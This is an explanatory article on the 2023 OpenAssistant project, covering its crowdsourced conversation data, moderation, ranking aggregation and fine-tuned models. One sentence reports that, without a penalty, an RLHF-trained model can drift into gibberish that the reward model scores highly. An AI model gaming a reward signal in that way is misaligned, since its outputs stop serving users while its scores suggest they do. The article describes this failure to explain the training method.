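# The OpenAssistant project: its launch, models and closure in 2023

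## What OpenAssistant set out to copy from ChatGPT

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. It formed around LAION, a German non-profit that publishes free datasets for training AI models. Volunteers wrote conversations between a person and an imagined assistant and ranked one another's answers. The organisers published the results for anyone to train on. The first dataset and models came out on 15 April 2023, and the project closed that October.

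The organisers mainly wanted to copy a training method. OpenAI had publicly described the method in early 2022 but had not released the human-written data behind it, so the project had to find people to write similar data.

### Why a base model answers requests badly

A large language model begins as a base model, a neural network that has learned from a huge body of mostly web text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to paying customers before ChatGPT, is the standard example. A base model continues whatever text it is given. This works badly for requests, because instructions on web pages often appear in lists of similar instructions, so the model may respond to an instruction by adding another one. Fortune (2022) gave the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, to which the model might well respond with similar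 prompts about climate change or the big bang.

OpenAI's own researchers also found that GPT-3 could continue a prompt instead of answering it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and it wrote three more story assignments. When they asked what a list in a short program was for, it gave four multiple-choice options without picking one. They chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior, and GPT-3 does answer the programming question about half the time.

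So GPT-3 often had the ability already, and users could draw it out by putting a few worked examples before the request, which gave the model a pattern of question and answer to continue. In side-by-side comparisons, reviewers hired by Ouyang and colleagues preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with extra training on human data, to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and still preferred it to GPT-3 with worked examples 71% of the time. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), described the extra training as a way to unlock what GPT-3 could already do.

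### The InstructGPT recipe

The extra training had three stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For about 13,000 prompts, contractors wrote the answer they would want an assistant to give, and Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations.

Next, for about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own replies from best to worst. Each ranking yielded many pairwise comparisons, from six for four replies to 36 for nine. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. The further one reply's number is above another's, the more likely a person is to prefer it. Direct scores, such as marks out of ten, are noisy because people's scales differ so much, according to *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a December 2022 explainer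 from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets.

The last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs no new human labels. The SFT model writes replies to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model in small steps to make high-scoring replies more probable. Ouyang and colleagues also penalized the model for straying from its SFT version. Hugging Face warns that without this penalty, the model can start producing gibberish that scores well.

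Reviewers preferred the replies of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) kept InstructGPT's training method but changed how it collected the data. Its trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. They also ranked alternative replies drawn from their chats with the bot. OpenAssistant would ask volunteers to do the same writing and ranking.

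### Why human data was the scarce part

The computing requirements looked encouraging for anyone hoping to repeat this outside a company. Ouyang and colleagues reported that training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations a second. For the largest InstructGPT model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and RLHF took 60, together less than 2% of the GPT-3 figure. Other groups had already released base models for free download, so a volunteer project could start from one of those and run only the SFT and RLHF stages.

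OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the agencies Upwork and Scale AI to produce its training data. It chose them with a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It also had realistic prompts that customers were already typing into its test interface. Ouyang and colleagues described the cost of the data as modest compared with that of training GPT-3, but to save money they had only one contractor judge most comparisons.

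Hugging Face called well-written human answers "very costly" and thought academic labs probably couldn't afford even the cheaper ranking data. It said that getting such answers often requires hiring part-time staff, because product users and crowdsourcing can't supply them. OpenAssistant was a bet that crowdsourcing could produce answers of this quality.

Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) complain in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, the project's own paper, that human feedback data is "expensive to create and often remains proprietary". Some was already public. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had released one large preference dataset, and OpenAI had released a smaller one for summarisation. But these recorded people's judgements, mostly of text that models had written, so they could be used to train a reward model but contained few human-written answers for SFT to imitate.

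Researchers could also use FLAN and T0, free collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on each collection, and reviewers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models in 78% and 79% of comparisons. Part of the reason is probably that academic datasets focus on classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

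### LAION and the founders

LAION is short for Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network. Bloomberg's *A High School Teacher's Free Image Database Powers AI Unicorns* (2023) describes it as the passion project of Christoph Schuhmann, a high school physics and computer science teacher who lives on the outskirts of Hamburg and works on it with a small team of volunteers. Its best-known dataset, LAION-5B, was released in March 2022 and contains more than five billion links to web images, each with a caption. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download from August 2022, was trained on it.

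Kilcher, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *We Need Your Help!*, the founders' public appeal for data, list Schuhmann, Huu Nguyen, Yannic Kilcher and Andreas Köpf as the four co-founders, with Köpf also serving as team lead. Hahn, in *OpenAssistant*, a report for the German technology site heise, names Köpf, a developer, and Kilcher as the driving force. Kilcher brought an audience from his YouTube channel on machine learning, which had over 230,000 subscribers according to Krohn (2023) in *OpenAssistant*. Krohn adds that Kilcher had a doctorate from ETH Zürich and was chief technology officer of DeepJudge, a Swiss legal-software start-up.

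LAION had a small formal role. Kilcher and von Rütte's team thank it for legal input and for acting as the website's addressee. On an early organising page, LAION's *Open Replication of ChatGPT*, the participants call themselves "a collection of communities around the LAION and Yannic Kilcher Discord servers" (Discord is a group-chat service), which probably describes the project better than LAION's formal role does. Newcomers joined a chat channel, looked at a shared task board and took any unclaimed job. The code on that page was still named Open-Chat-GPT.

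The organisers saw Stable Diffusion as a precedent. In the README, the introductory page of the project's code, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, they wrote that it had "helped the world make art and images in new ways" and that they hoped to do something comparable for language. The comparison makes the plan look a little easier than it was. LAION could gather billions of captions because website owners had already written them for other purposes, but the web had no similar stock of good assistant answers. Question-and-answer sites came closest, and the organisers planned to draw on Quora, Stack Overflow and Reddit, but only to supplement what volunteers would write.

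By April 2023 the project had a second aim, which the README does not mention. Kilcher and colleagues argued that a few laboratories had monopolised good data, which held back outside research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. The InstructGPT paper gives some support to this argument. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the preferences of their contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and to their own preferences, because they wrote the contractors' instructions. Without comparable data, outsiders could hardly test what a different group would have produced.

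### When the project began

The Decoder, an AI news site, puts the start of OpenAssistant in December 2022, while Willison, in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, puts it in January 2023. Records from the time support December as the start of development. The code repository dates from 13 December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Mill (2022) quotes the README's vision and plan in *Open Assistant*, a personal note of 29 December. Stanley (2023), a contributor, wrote on 15 April of having worked on the project for "the last four months".

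Development of OpenAssistant began by mid-December 2022. In slides dated 4 January 2023, the project gave 15 January as the expected start of crowdsourcing. The exact day the collection website opened is harder to establish, but public collection was under way by 5 February at the latest, when the founders directed readers to the site to contribute.

### The original plan

The organisers promised in the README to produce a first working version "as fast as possible", and they adopted the stages of InstructGPT. They would first collect more than 50,000 human-written pairs of prompt and response. A leaderboard, and free merchandise for the top contributors, would motivate volunteers, and reviewers would keep out spam, toxic text and personal information. The organisers would then sample several replies to each prompt and ask users to rank them. They would train a reward model on the rankings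 and then apply RLHF. The improved model could supply replies for another round.

The target of 50,000 was nearly four times the roughly 13,000 prompts for which OpenAI had bought demonstrations. In its undated roadmap slides, OpenAssistant calls the number an estimate and gives InstructGPT's figures in a footnote, but doesn't explain how it got from one to the other. Perhaps the organisers wanted a margin for uneven work, since nobody would screen the volunteers as OpenAI had screened its contractors. They worried about unreliable and malicious users, and planned to collect several independent votes on each ranking. Unpaid volunteers made this easier, whereas OpenAI had paid its contractors and usually collected only one.

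The slides list GPT-J, CodeGen ("surprisingly promising"), Flan-T5 and GPT-JT as candidate base models, all free to download and far smaller than GPT-3. The organisers wanted an assistant small enough for people to run at home, and documentation hosted by LAION specifies a single high-end consumer graphics card.

"We are not going to stop at replicating ChatGPT," the OpenAssistant team wrote in the README. They wanted an assistant that would do "meaningful work", operate other software through its programming interfaces, look up information as it worked, and let anyone personalise or extend it. Looking up information would also help with the hardware goal, because a model that can consult a search engine needs to store fewer facts in its parameters. The roadmap set a larger goal, a "single, unifying platform" through which all other systems would interact with people.

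OpenAssistant's organisers planned in their slides to have a usable first assistant, trained with RLHF, in January 2023. Search, personalisation and external tools were to come in the first quarter of the year, and third-party extensions, device control and media other than text in the second. This schedule seems unrealistic for a volunteer group only weeks old, and the first models arrived in mid-April, without RLHF according to The Decoder. The organisers were in a hurry because they wanted a prototype out "while we still have momentum". They expected data collection to take the most effort, and marked it as "the bulk of the work" in their list of the project's main efforts.

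## How volunteers wrote and ranked the conversations

More than 13,000 volunteers built the first OpenAssistant dataset on the project's website, contributing one message or one judgement at a time. The software joined these pieces into conversation trees. Each tree begins with one opening prompt, followed by alternative replies that can each have follow-ups of their own, so any path from the opening prompt to a later message reads as a conversation. The person asking is called the prompter and the one answering is called the assistant, and volunteers normally played both roles.

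OpenAssistant's dataset page shows an example tree that starts with the question "Why can't we divide by 0?" and branches into two competing answers. Below the second, a prompter complains that math is confusing and mentions irrational numbers, and the assistant explains what those are. Branching lets people rank several answers to the same message to train the reward model.

### From opening prompt to finished tree

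Writing opening prompts was so popular that the organisers had to ration it. Kilcher and colleagues describe a lottery in which the software picked a limited number of prompts at random and left the rest waiting. Under their published settings, at most 100 trees could be active at once, and the site stopped requesting new prompts in a language once more than 1,000 were waiting. They changed the settings during collection, so these numbers and the ones below reflect the settings around the time of the paper.

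Three volunteers reviewed each opening prompt, which needed a score of 0.6 to pass. If the score was the share of reviewers who approved, two out of three were enough. This review mattered more than the later ones because dozens of tasks could depend on a single prompt. If the reviewers found spam or unsuitable content, the software marked the tree "aborted low-grade" and stopped working on it. Volunteers evidently reviewed many prompts before the lottery, because OpenAssistant published a file of approved prompts that includes some still waiting in the lottery. The paper, however, places the lottery before the review.

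Once a prompt was approved, the site asked volunteers to answer it as the assistant, and later to follow up as the prompter. Under the site's settings, any message could have at most two replies, and each assistant reply was meant to get one follow-up. The resulting tree of messages could be at most five levels deep, and the goal was nine messages. A tree that filled out evenly would reach nine on its fourth level, with the opening prompt, two answers, one follow-up to each answer and two answers to each follow-up. When assigning reply tasks, the software favoured messages with fewer than two replies, presumably because ranking requires at least two.

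Three volunteers also reviewed each reply, again with a threshold of 0.6. They said whether it was spam and whether it broke the guidelines, and they could rate its quality, creativity, humour, politeness and harmlessness on five-point scales. Volunteers were asked for the full set of ratings on every assistant reply but on only about one in ten prompter follow-ups. Kilcher and colleagues wanted the follow-ups to be varied and had no strict quality requirements for them.

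Some trees stopped early. The software halted a tree if more than 25 people skipped the chance to reply to one of its messages, and moderators could also halt one by hand. The software also deleted any reply with more than four red flags.

The surviving trees went on to ranking. LAION's *Get Message Tree State*, a page of the project's technical documentation, lists ranking as a separate stage, with a backlog of trees waiting to enter it. Volunteers saw the replies to one message and dragged them into order of preference. They could also mark all of them as factually incorrect. Once three people had ranked the replies and moderation had finished, the tree was complete and the organisers could export it for training.

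### Why the tasks were so small

A full nine-message tree requires 45 tasks from volunteers. They have to write the nine messages, review each message three times (27 reviews), and rank three sets of competing answers three times each (nine rankings).

Volunteers on OpenAssistant's site could contribute a single answer, which somebody else could later review or continue from. Kilcher and colleagues say they chose this design because an unpaid volunteer might answer one question and never come back, leaving most of a conversation unwritten. OpenAI, by contrast, could expect its paid trainers to finish the conversations they wrote for ChatGPT. Volunteers could pick a type of task or accept a random one, and the random choice took account of what the conversation trees needed at the time.

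The design had a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. The person who wrote a follow-up often hadn't asked the original question, so they couldn't know whether the answer had helped. Whoever wrote that math is confusing may have been comfortable with it. Many follow-ups are therefore guesses at what an interested user would say next.

### Merging the rankings

Because people often disagree about which of two answers is better, Kilcher and colleagues combined the rankings of each set of replies into a single order. They treated each ranking as a ballot and merged them using ranked pairs, a voting method that T. N. Tideman published in 1987.

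For every pair of replies, the method counts how many people preferred one to the other. It then sorts these preferences from the largest majority to the smallest and accepts them one by one, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. The final order begins with the reply that no other reply beats. The method then removes that reply and repeats the step to find the next one.

Kilcher and colleagues give an example with three voters. Two rank reply A over B over C, and the third ranks B over A over C. All three prefer both A and B to C, so the method accepts those preferences first. It then accepts the preference for A over B, which has two votes to one and doesn't contradict the first two. No reply beats A, so A comes first, followed by B and then C.

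The skipping matters when the majorities form a circle. Suppose nine people rank three replies. Four choose the order A, B, C, three choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B. Each person's order is consistent, but most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

| Preference | Votes for | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over C | 7 | 2 | accepted |
| A over B | 6 | 3 | accepted |
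| C over A | 5 | 4 | skipped |

The first two preferences already put A above C, so the method can't also put C above A. The final order is A, B, C, even though five of the nine voters prefer C to A. Any order would overrule some majority here, and ranked pairs overrules the narrowest one.

This works less neatly with three voters, the number in OpenAssistant's settings. If three people rank three replies and the majorities form a circle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), every majority must be two to one. All three people can't prefer A to B, because at least one of them must prefer both B to C and C to A, and therefore B to A. Since no majority is narrower than the others, the result depends on how the software breaks ties.

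This problem probably didn't come up often, because the published settings allowed at most two replies per message, and two replies can't form a circle. Some messages do seem to have had more under other settings. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), an eye-tracking study that reused the data, picked the replies ranked furthest apart for each prompt, which suggests that some prompts had more than two.

The dataset records only each message's final rank, so anyone studying human preferences can't tell a unanimous preference from a two-to-one split. Volunteers mostly ranked replies written by other people, while OpenAI's contractors had ranked replies from the model being trained. This difference may have weakened OpenAssistant's RLHF.

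### Warnings in place of refusals

The organisers gave volunteers written rules for every type of task. LAION's *Guidelines* asks for assistant replies that are polite, friendly, concise and based on credible sources. It also asks writers to say when something is unverified and, if the user wants an opinion, to present at least two common viewpoints without adopting any of them.

Volunteers who ranked replies had to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first. They were supposed to rank a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct answer but above a wrong one, so that a model trained on the rankings would be less likely to make up answers. They were also supposed to ignore length, although the organisers had put a progress bar under the text box to encourage longer messages.

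Kilcher and colleagues based their approach to risky requests on informed consent, the principle that a person who understands a risk may decide whether to accept it. They didn't want the assistant to refuse whole categories of questions. When a user asked for advice on medicine, law or chemistry, volunteers had to explain the dangers, warn that a language model can be wrong, and tell the user not to act without a professional's opinion. The rules barred volunteers from dodging a question unless answering it would break another rule.

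Volunteers still weren't allowed to encourage violence or the violation of other people's rights, or to provide information useful for self-harm if they had good reason to suspect that the user intended to self-harm. What they wrote also had to be legal in Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and their own country.

Informed consent makes sense for someone who wants to try a home remedy, but it is a poor fit for a request that endangers somebody else, who hasn't agreed to the risk. For those requests, the organisers relied on the prohibitions. They also told prompters not to write requests that the assistant could only refuse, and not to attempt jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to override the assistant's purpose. These rules probably kept much unpleasant material out of the dataset, but also left models trained on it with few examples of how to refuse.

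Contributors could rate each guideline in a survey and propose changes through the project's public code repository.

### Moderation and pasted text

The software removed messages that several volunteers had marked as spam. If volunteers reported hate speech, sexual content or personal information, a human moderator checked the message. The moderators were also volunteers, and users far outnumbered them. To help moderators find troublemakers, the site had a page called the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes on their contributions. A moderator could delete a single message or everything a user had written.

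OpenAssistant later released the deleted and rejected messages in a separate file. Many of them aren't offensive. Common reasons for deletion included low quality and an incorrect language tag.

Volunteers earned points for their tasks, with more for writing an assistant reply than for writing an opening prompt. Many of the points for a reply came later, and only if other people ranked it highly. Volunteers could also lose points for writing spam. The site had daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards.

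Points for good answers also gave volunteers a reason to have ChatGPT write them. The guidelines forbade copying text from other sources "without editing" and added in bold, "This includes ChatGPT." Read literally, the rule allowed volunteers to paste in an answer and change a few words. Kilcher and colleagues write that they made a significant effort to prevent copied replies, but accept that some users may have entered text by automated means.

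Paid crowd workers were taking this shortcut in 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, hired people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise texts. From the workers' keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text, they estimated that between 33% and 46% had used a language model. A later experiment, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the rate at about 30% when workers had no instructions about using language models. Asking workers not to use them and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

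These figures don't transfer directly to OpenAssistant. Its volunteers weren't paid by the piece, so they had less reason to rush, and many had joined because they wanted an alternative to ChatGPT. But they were answering strangers' questions, which is what ChatGPT is designed to do. The experiment also suggests that a rule against pasting helps but doesn't solve a good part of the problem. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, and 44% had noticed language-model use in their crowdsourced data. Nearly all of those had expected it, but half hadn't been sure what precautions to take.

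OASST1 openly labels 8,576 messages as synthetic, so anyone who wants only human writing can filter them out. These messages are separate from any text that volunteers secretly pasted. In OpenAssistant's example of a labeled message, one of the project's own early models wrote the start of a story set in 2035. Three volunteers reviewed it like any other reply and gave it a quality score slightly below the middle of the scale.

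### What OASST1 contains

OASST1, the dataset the project released in April 2023, covers material from the website up to 12 April. It has 161,443 messages in 66,497 conversation trees, which vary widely in how complete they are.

| State of the tree | Trees | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Opening prompt only | 52,159 | 52,159 |
| Complete | 10,968 | 92,365 |
| Everything else | 3,370 | 16,919 |
| Total | 66,497 | 161,443 |

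The last group is the total minus the other two, and it includes trees that were still growing and trees that reviewers or moderators had stopped. Nearly four fifths of the trees are a single unanswered prompt. So about a third of the messages in the headline figure contain nothing for an assistant to imitate, although unanswered prompts can be used in RLHF. The published limit of 1,000 waiting prompts per language can't have applied throughout, since 35 languages would then have produced at most about 35,000 waiting prompts.

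The complete trees average 8.4 messages, close to the goal of nine. For most training, OpenAssistant recommends a file that excludes spam and deleted messages and contains 10,364 finished trees with 88,838 messages.

On a simple count, the organisers met their target of 50,000 prompt-response pairs. OASST1 has 69,614 assistant replies, and volunteers wrote about 61,000 of them even if every synthetic message is an assistant reply. The dataset has far fewer separate conversations than answers, because some replies are in abandoned trees and three of the nine messages in a complete tree typically come from the prompter. The final version, OASST2, grew to 208,584 messages.

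LAION advertised the release as "over 600k human-generated data points". This number probably combines the dataset's 152,867 human-written messages with its 461,292 quality ratings, for a total of about 614,000. If so, three quarters of the data points are ratings. The dataset has about three ratings per message, which is consistent with volunteers reviewing almost everything three times, including most of the unanswered prompts.

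OASST1 covers 35 languages, but most of its messages are in English or Spanish. The dataset page lists 71,956 English and 43,061 Spanish messages, about 45% and 27% of the total. A chart by Kilcher and colleagues gives 42.8% and 31.4%, so it may describe a different selection of messages. Russian is third with 9,089 messages. Only 13 languages have more than 1,000 messages, and Slovak has the fewest, with 19.

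The number of people who speak a language explains little of its share of the messages. There are more than twice as many messages in Catalan as in Japanese, and more in Basque than in Arabic. Publicity seems to have mattered more. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the Spanish share to prominent figures in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community, and thank Carlos Santana by name for promoting the website.

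Kilcher and colleagues also sorted the English messages into 33 topics with a statistical method that groups words by how often they appear together. The topics include cooking, music, biology and quantum physics. Several are about code, files and data, and one is about training language models, which is unsurprising because the project recruited through machine-learning channels.

### Who the volunteers were

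Over 13,500 people completed more than 625,000 tasks. That is about 46 tasks each, roughly the amount of work in one complete tree. The average is a poor guide to what a typical volunteer did, because a small number of very active users produced a significant share of the dataset. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the dataset probably overrepresents those users' values and interests.

Other volunteer projects have also relied on a few contributors, and the problem can be especially severe in small languages. *Aya Dataset* (2024), which describes a later multilingual collection, reports a median of 15 contributors per language. Zulu and Sindhi had only one each. OASST1's 19 Slovak messages could easily reflect the habits of one or two people. The English and Spanish parts are less vulnerable to this, but a model trained on them may still pick up the style of a few enthusiasts.

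The known demographics of the contributors come from a voluntary survey that the organisers announced on the project's Discord server. They had 226 responses when the paper appeared in April and 270 by the October version. The respondents were 89.1% male, with a median age of 26. In April, 10 of the 226 identified as female.

Even 270 people are just 2% of the contributors, and those who responded used Discord and were active around the time of the announcement. The survey was also in English, so it probably missed many of the people who wrote the Spanish messages. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge these biases, and in April they planned to email registered users and translate the questions. The true share of men could be noticeably lower or higher than 89%, but the error would have to be very large for the contributors to resemble the general public.

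OASST1 gave outside researchers data from a different group of people than OpenAI's contractors, but that group was unusually narrow in age and gender. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that more constrained tasks, such as conversations on the topic of a random Wikipedia page, could reduce the effect of this narrowness. This would vary the topics more, but the same people would still decide what counts as a good answer.

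The respondents were more varied in education, motivation and knowledge of AI, and about 40% had never contributed to a project like this. In April, 94% were glad to have taken part and 62% found the tasks enjoyable, although 40% found them repetitive. 59% thought the messages they saw when rating or ranking were "really high quality", and 11% disagreed. This is only mild evidence that the writing was good, because many of the respondents had helped to write it.

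### How well moderation removed toxic messages

Kilcher and colleagues tested the moderation with Detoxify, a freely available classifier that scores text for toxicity and five related categories, such as threats and insults. They compared 3,422 deleted messages with 71,359 that stayed in the dataset. They left out unfinished trees, where moderators might still delete messages. They could test only English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian, which make up over 83% of the messages.

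The deleted messages had an average toxicity score of 4.6%, against 1.0% for the ones that stayed. The gap was proportionally wider for sexually explicit content, at 1.4% against 0.2%, and the deleted messages scored higher in all six categories. These percentages are averages of the classifier's scores, not the share of messages that were toxic or explicit.

The comparison shows that volunteers and moderators tended to remove the messages that the classifier rated as worse. It doesn't prove that moderation was effective, although Kilcher and colleagues take it as proof, because average scores don't show how many harmful messages got through. If the scores were accurate probabilities, they would imply about 160 toxic messages among the deleted ones and about 700 among those that stayed, because so many more stayed. The scores are probably not that accurate, since small scores on thousands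 of harmless messages add up. The same averages could come from a clean dataset or from one with several hundred toxic messages.

The deleted messages scored low because moderators also deleted text for factual errors, bad grammar and wrong language tags, and deleting a message meant deleting every reply below it. A toxicity classifier wouldn't flag most of that text. It also can't detect a confident falsehood or dangerous medical advice in polite language, which may be more serious failures for an assistant. Kilcher and colleagues warn that unsafe content may remain, and they recommend using the models only for academic research.

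## The models trained on the volunteer data

OpenAssistant's team started training models while volunteers were still writing conversations, and it was still releasing new models in August 2023. For each release, the team fine-tuned another organisation's base model on the volunteers' data. The base model's licence therefore determined what the team could publish and how others could use it.

### The first Pythia models

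The team built its earliest releases on Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter base model from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. According to the model's documentation, *pythia 12b*, anyone may fine-tune and deploy it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also permits commercial use. EleutherAI designed the Pythia models for research, especially into the inner workings of language models. Strong performance wasn't a goal, but EleutherAI found that the models did at least as well as similar models of the same size.

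OpenAssistant first uploaded *oasst-sft-1-pythia-12b* on 9 March 2023, according to the model's file history. The team reports in the documentation for that version, *Open-Assistant SFT-1 12B Model*, that it was trained on about 22,000 human demonstrations from before 7 March. That was already more than OpenAI had bought for InstructGPT.

The team warned that the model was "known to fail horribly" at maths and coding, and that its answers often contained convincing falsehoods. Their own sample answer, on the history of memes, wrongly dates the word "meme" to the 1990s while tracing it to Richard Dawkins's book *The Selfish Gene*, which came out in 1976.

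Köpf, under the user name andreaskoepf (2023), uploaded a third version, *oasst-sft-3-pythia-12b-epoch-3.5*, on 30 March. The fourth version used volunteer data up to 25 March. The history of OpenAssistant's *oasst-sft-4-pythia-12b-epoch-3.5* (2023) shows that it was on Hugging Face by 11 April.

### The April release and Meta's licence

In the paper that accompanied the public release of 15 April, Kilcher and colleagues list fine-tuned versions of Pythia-12B, LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-30B. LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta had offered to researchers in February, was stronger than Pythia, but its licence ruled out commercial use. Kilcher and colleagues used the Pythia version for their preference study against ChatGPT because it was the only one that anybody could use.

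OpenAssistant posted the LLaMA-30B files on 22 April, a week after the announcement, according to the history of its *oasst-sft-6-llama-30b-xor* (2023). Meta's licence didn't let other people distribute LLaMA. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters only slightly, so publishing the fine-tuned model would have come close to publishing LLaMA itself.

OpenAssistant got around this by publishing only the difference between LLaMA and the fine-tuned model. A program compared the two models' files bit by bit using XOR, an operation that gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. If eight bits of LLaMA were 10110010 and the fine-tuned version had 10110111, the published file would contain 00000101. Anyone with LLaMA could recover 10110111 by applying XOR to the original bits and the published ones, but the published file was useless without LLaMA.

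A user's copy of LLaMA had to match the team's exactly, so users had to install particular versions of several programs, convert LLaMA to a different file format and compare the results with a list of checksums (short fingerprints of each file). The team had tested the process only on Linux, and some users reported that it failed on Windows.

For people who couldn't get LLaMA from Meta, OpenAssistant linked to a converted copy uploaded by another Hugging Face user, but offered no support for using it. The XOR files may have satisfied Meta's licence, but because of that link they did little to restrict who could run OpenAssistant's model.

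The April models had only SFT. In that month's paper, Kilcher and colleagues said RLHF on LLaMA-30B was still under way. They uploaded an RLHF version, again as XOR files, on 8 May, according to the history of OpenAssistant's *oasst-rlhf-2-llama-30b-7k-steps-xor* (2023). In their first roadmap, the organisers had planned an RLHF assistant for January.

### Falcon and Llama 2

Falcon-40B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, gave the project a large base model without Meta's restrictions. The institute at first wanted a 10% fee from anyone earning more than $1 million from commercial uses of Falcon, but quickly switched to a more permissive licence, according to *Falcon Ascends*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The new licence was Apache 2.0, the same as Pythia's, so OpenAssistant could publish complete fine-tuned models. It uploaded two, on 2 and 4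 June, according to the histories of OpenAssistant's *falcon-40b-sft-top1-560* (2023) and *falcon-40b-sft-mix-1226* (2023).

In July, Meta released Llama 2 under a looser licence than LLaMA's. People could redistribute the model and use it commercially, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. The licence also barred everyone from using Llama 2's output to improve other language models. OpenAssistant fine-tuned several versions of Llama 2. Listings on a hosting service, *OpenAssistant/llama2-13b-megacode2-oasst* (2023) and *OpenAssistant/codellama-13b-oasst-sft-v10* (2023), date two of the smaller models to 14 and 26 August.

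The largest model had 70 billion parameters. In its documentation, *Open-Assistant Llama2 70B SFT v10*, the team recommends running it with Meta's standard system message, a block of instructions placed before the conversation that includes directions to avoid harmful, unethical or dangerous content. OpenAssistant's rules for volunteers favored warnings over refusals, so the recommended message probably made the assistant more cautious than the volunteers' examples would have.

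| Uploaded in 2023 | Model | Training | Base model's licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Pythia-12B, first version | SFT | Apache 2.0 |
| 30 March | Pythia-12B, third version | SFT | Apache 2.0 |
| By 11 April | Pythia-12B, fourth version | SFT | Apache 2.0 |
| 22 April | LLaMA-30B | SFT | Non-commercial |
| By 7 May | Pythia-12B, eighth version | SFT | Apache 2.0 |
| 8 May | LLaMA-30B | SFT and RLHF | Non-commercial |
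| 2 June | Falcon-40B, volunteer data only | SFT | Apache 2.0 |
| 4 June | Falcon-40B, mixed data | SFT | Apache 2.0 |
| August | Llama 2 and CodeLlama, 13B | SFT | Llama 2 licence |

The date for the eighth Pythia version comes from OpenAssistant's *pythia-12b-sft-v8-7k-steps* (2023).

### Supervised fine-tuning on threads

Kilcher and colleagues trained the models on threads, each one a path down a conversation tree. Their software put one special marker before each prompter message, another before each assistant message, and an end marker after every turn. To get an answer from the finished model, a user's program sends the conversation so far, followed by the assistant marker. The model still only continues text, but its training makes a reply the most likely continuation.

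During training, the model processed the whole thread but learned only from the assistant's replies. For each token in a reply, it assigned a probability to the token the volunteer had written. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the average of −ln(probability) over those tokens. If a reply has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is about 0.77. If it gave all three a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. The software left the prompter's tokens out of this average because there was no reason to train the assistant to write users' questions.

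The training settings also left out 15 of the volunteers' 35 languages. The 20 they list are all European. They include Catalan but not Japanese, Arabic, Basque or Slovak, so volunteers who wrote in those four languages had no influence on the models trained this way. The list probably came from LLaMA, whose pretraining data included Wikipedia in the same 20 languages. The team also used it for the fourth Pythia version, even though the team describes that model as English.

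*Open-Assistant Falcon 40B SFT OASST-TOP1 Model* reports that OpenAssistant trained its first Falcon model only on the replies volunteers ranked highest, making about seven and a half passes through them. Repeating a small dataset this often can make a model memorise it. To reduce the risk, the team used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, at a rate of up to 30%. Training only on top-ranked replies is a much simpler way to use rankings than RLHF, and it needs no reward model.

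### Training the reward model

Kilcher and colleagues built reward models by replacing a language model's last layer, which normally produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single score for the last reply in the conversation. They released several, including one based on a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters.

If volunteers have ranked K replies to the same message, there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs to compare. The loss is the average over those pairs:

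loss = −average of ln σ(r(better) − r(worse))

Here r is the model's score for a reply, and "better" and "worse" refer to the volunteers' ranking. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability that people would prefer the first reply. Suppose the volunteers ranked three replies in the order A, B, C, and the model scores them 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5.

| Pair | Difference in score | Predicted probability | Loss |
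|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| A over C | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| B over C | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The average loss is about 0.33. A model that gave all three replies the same score would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave these scores in the reverse order would have a loss of about 1.33. Training adjusts the parameters to widen the score gaps that match the volunteers' rankings and to close or reverse the ones that don't.

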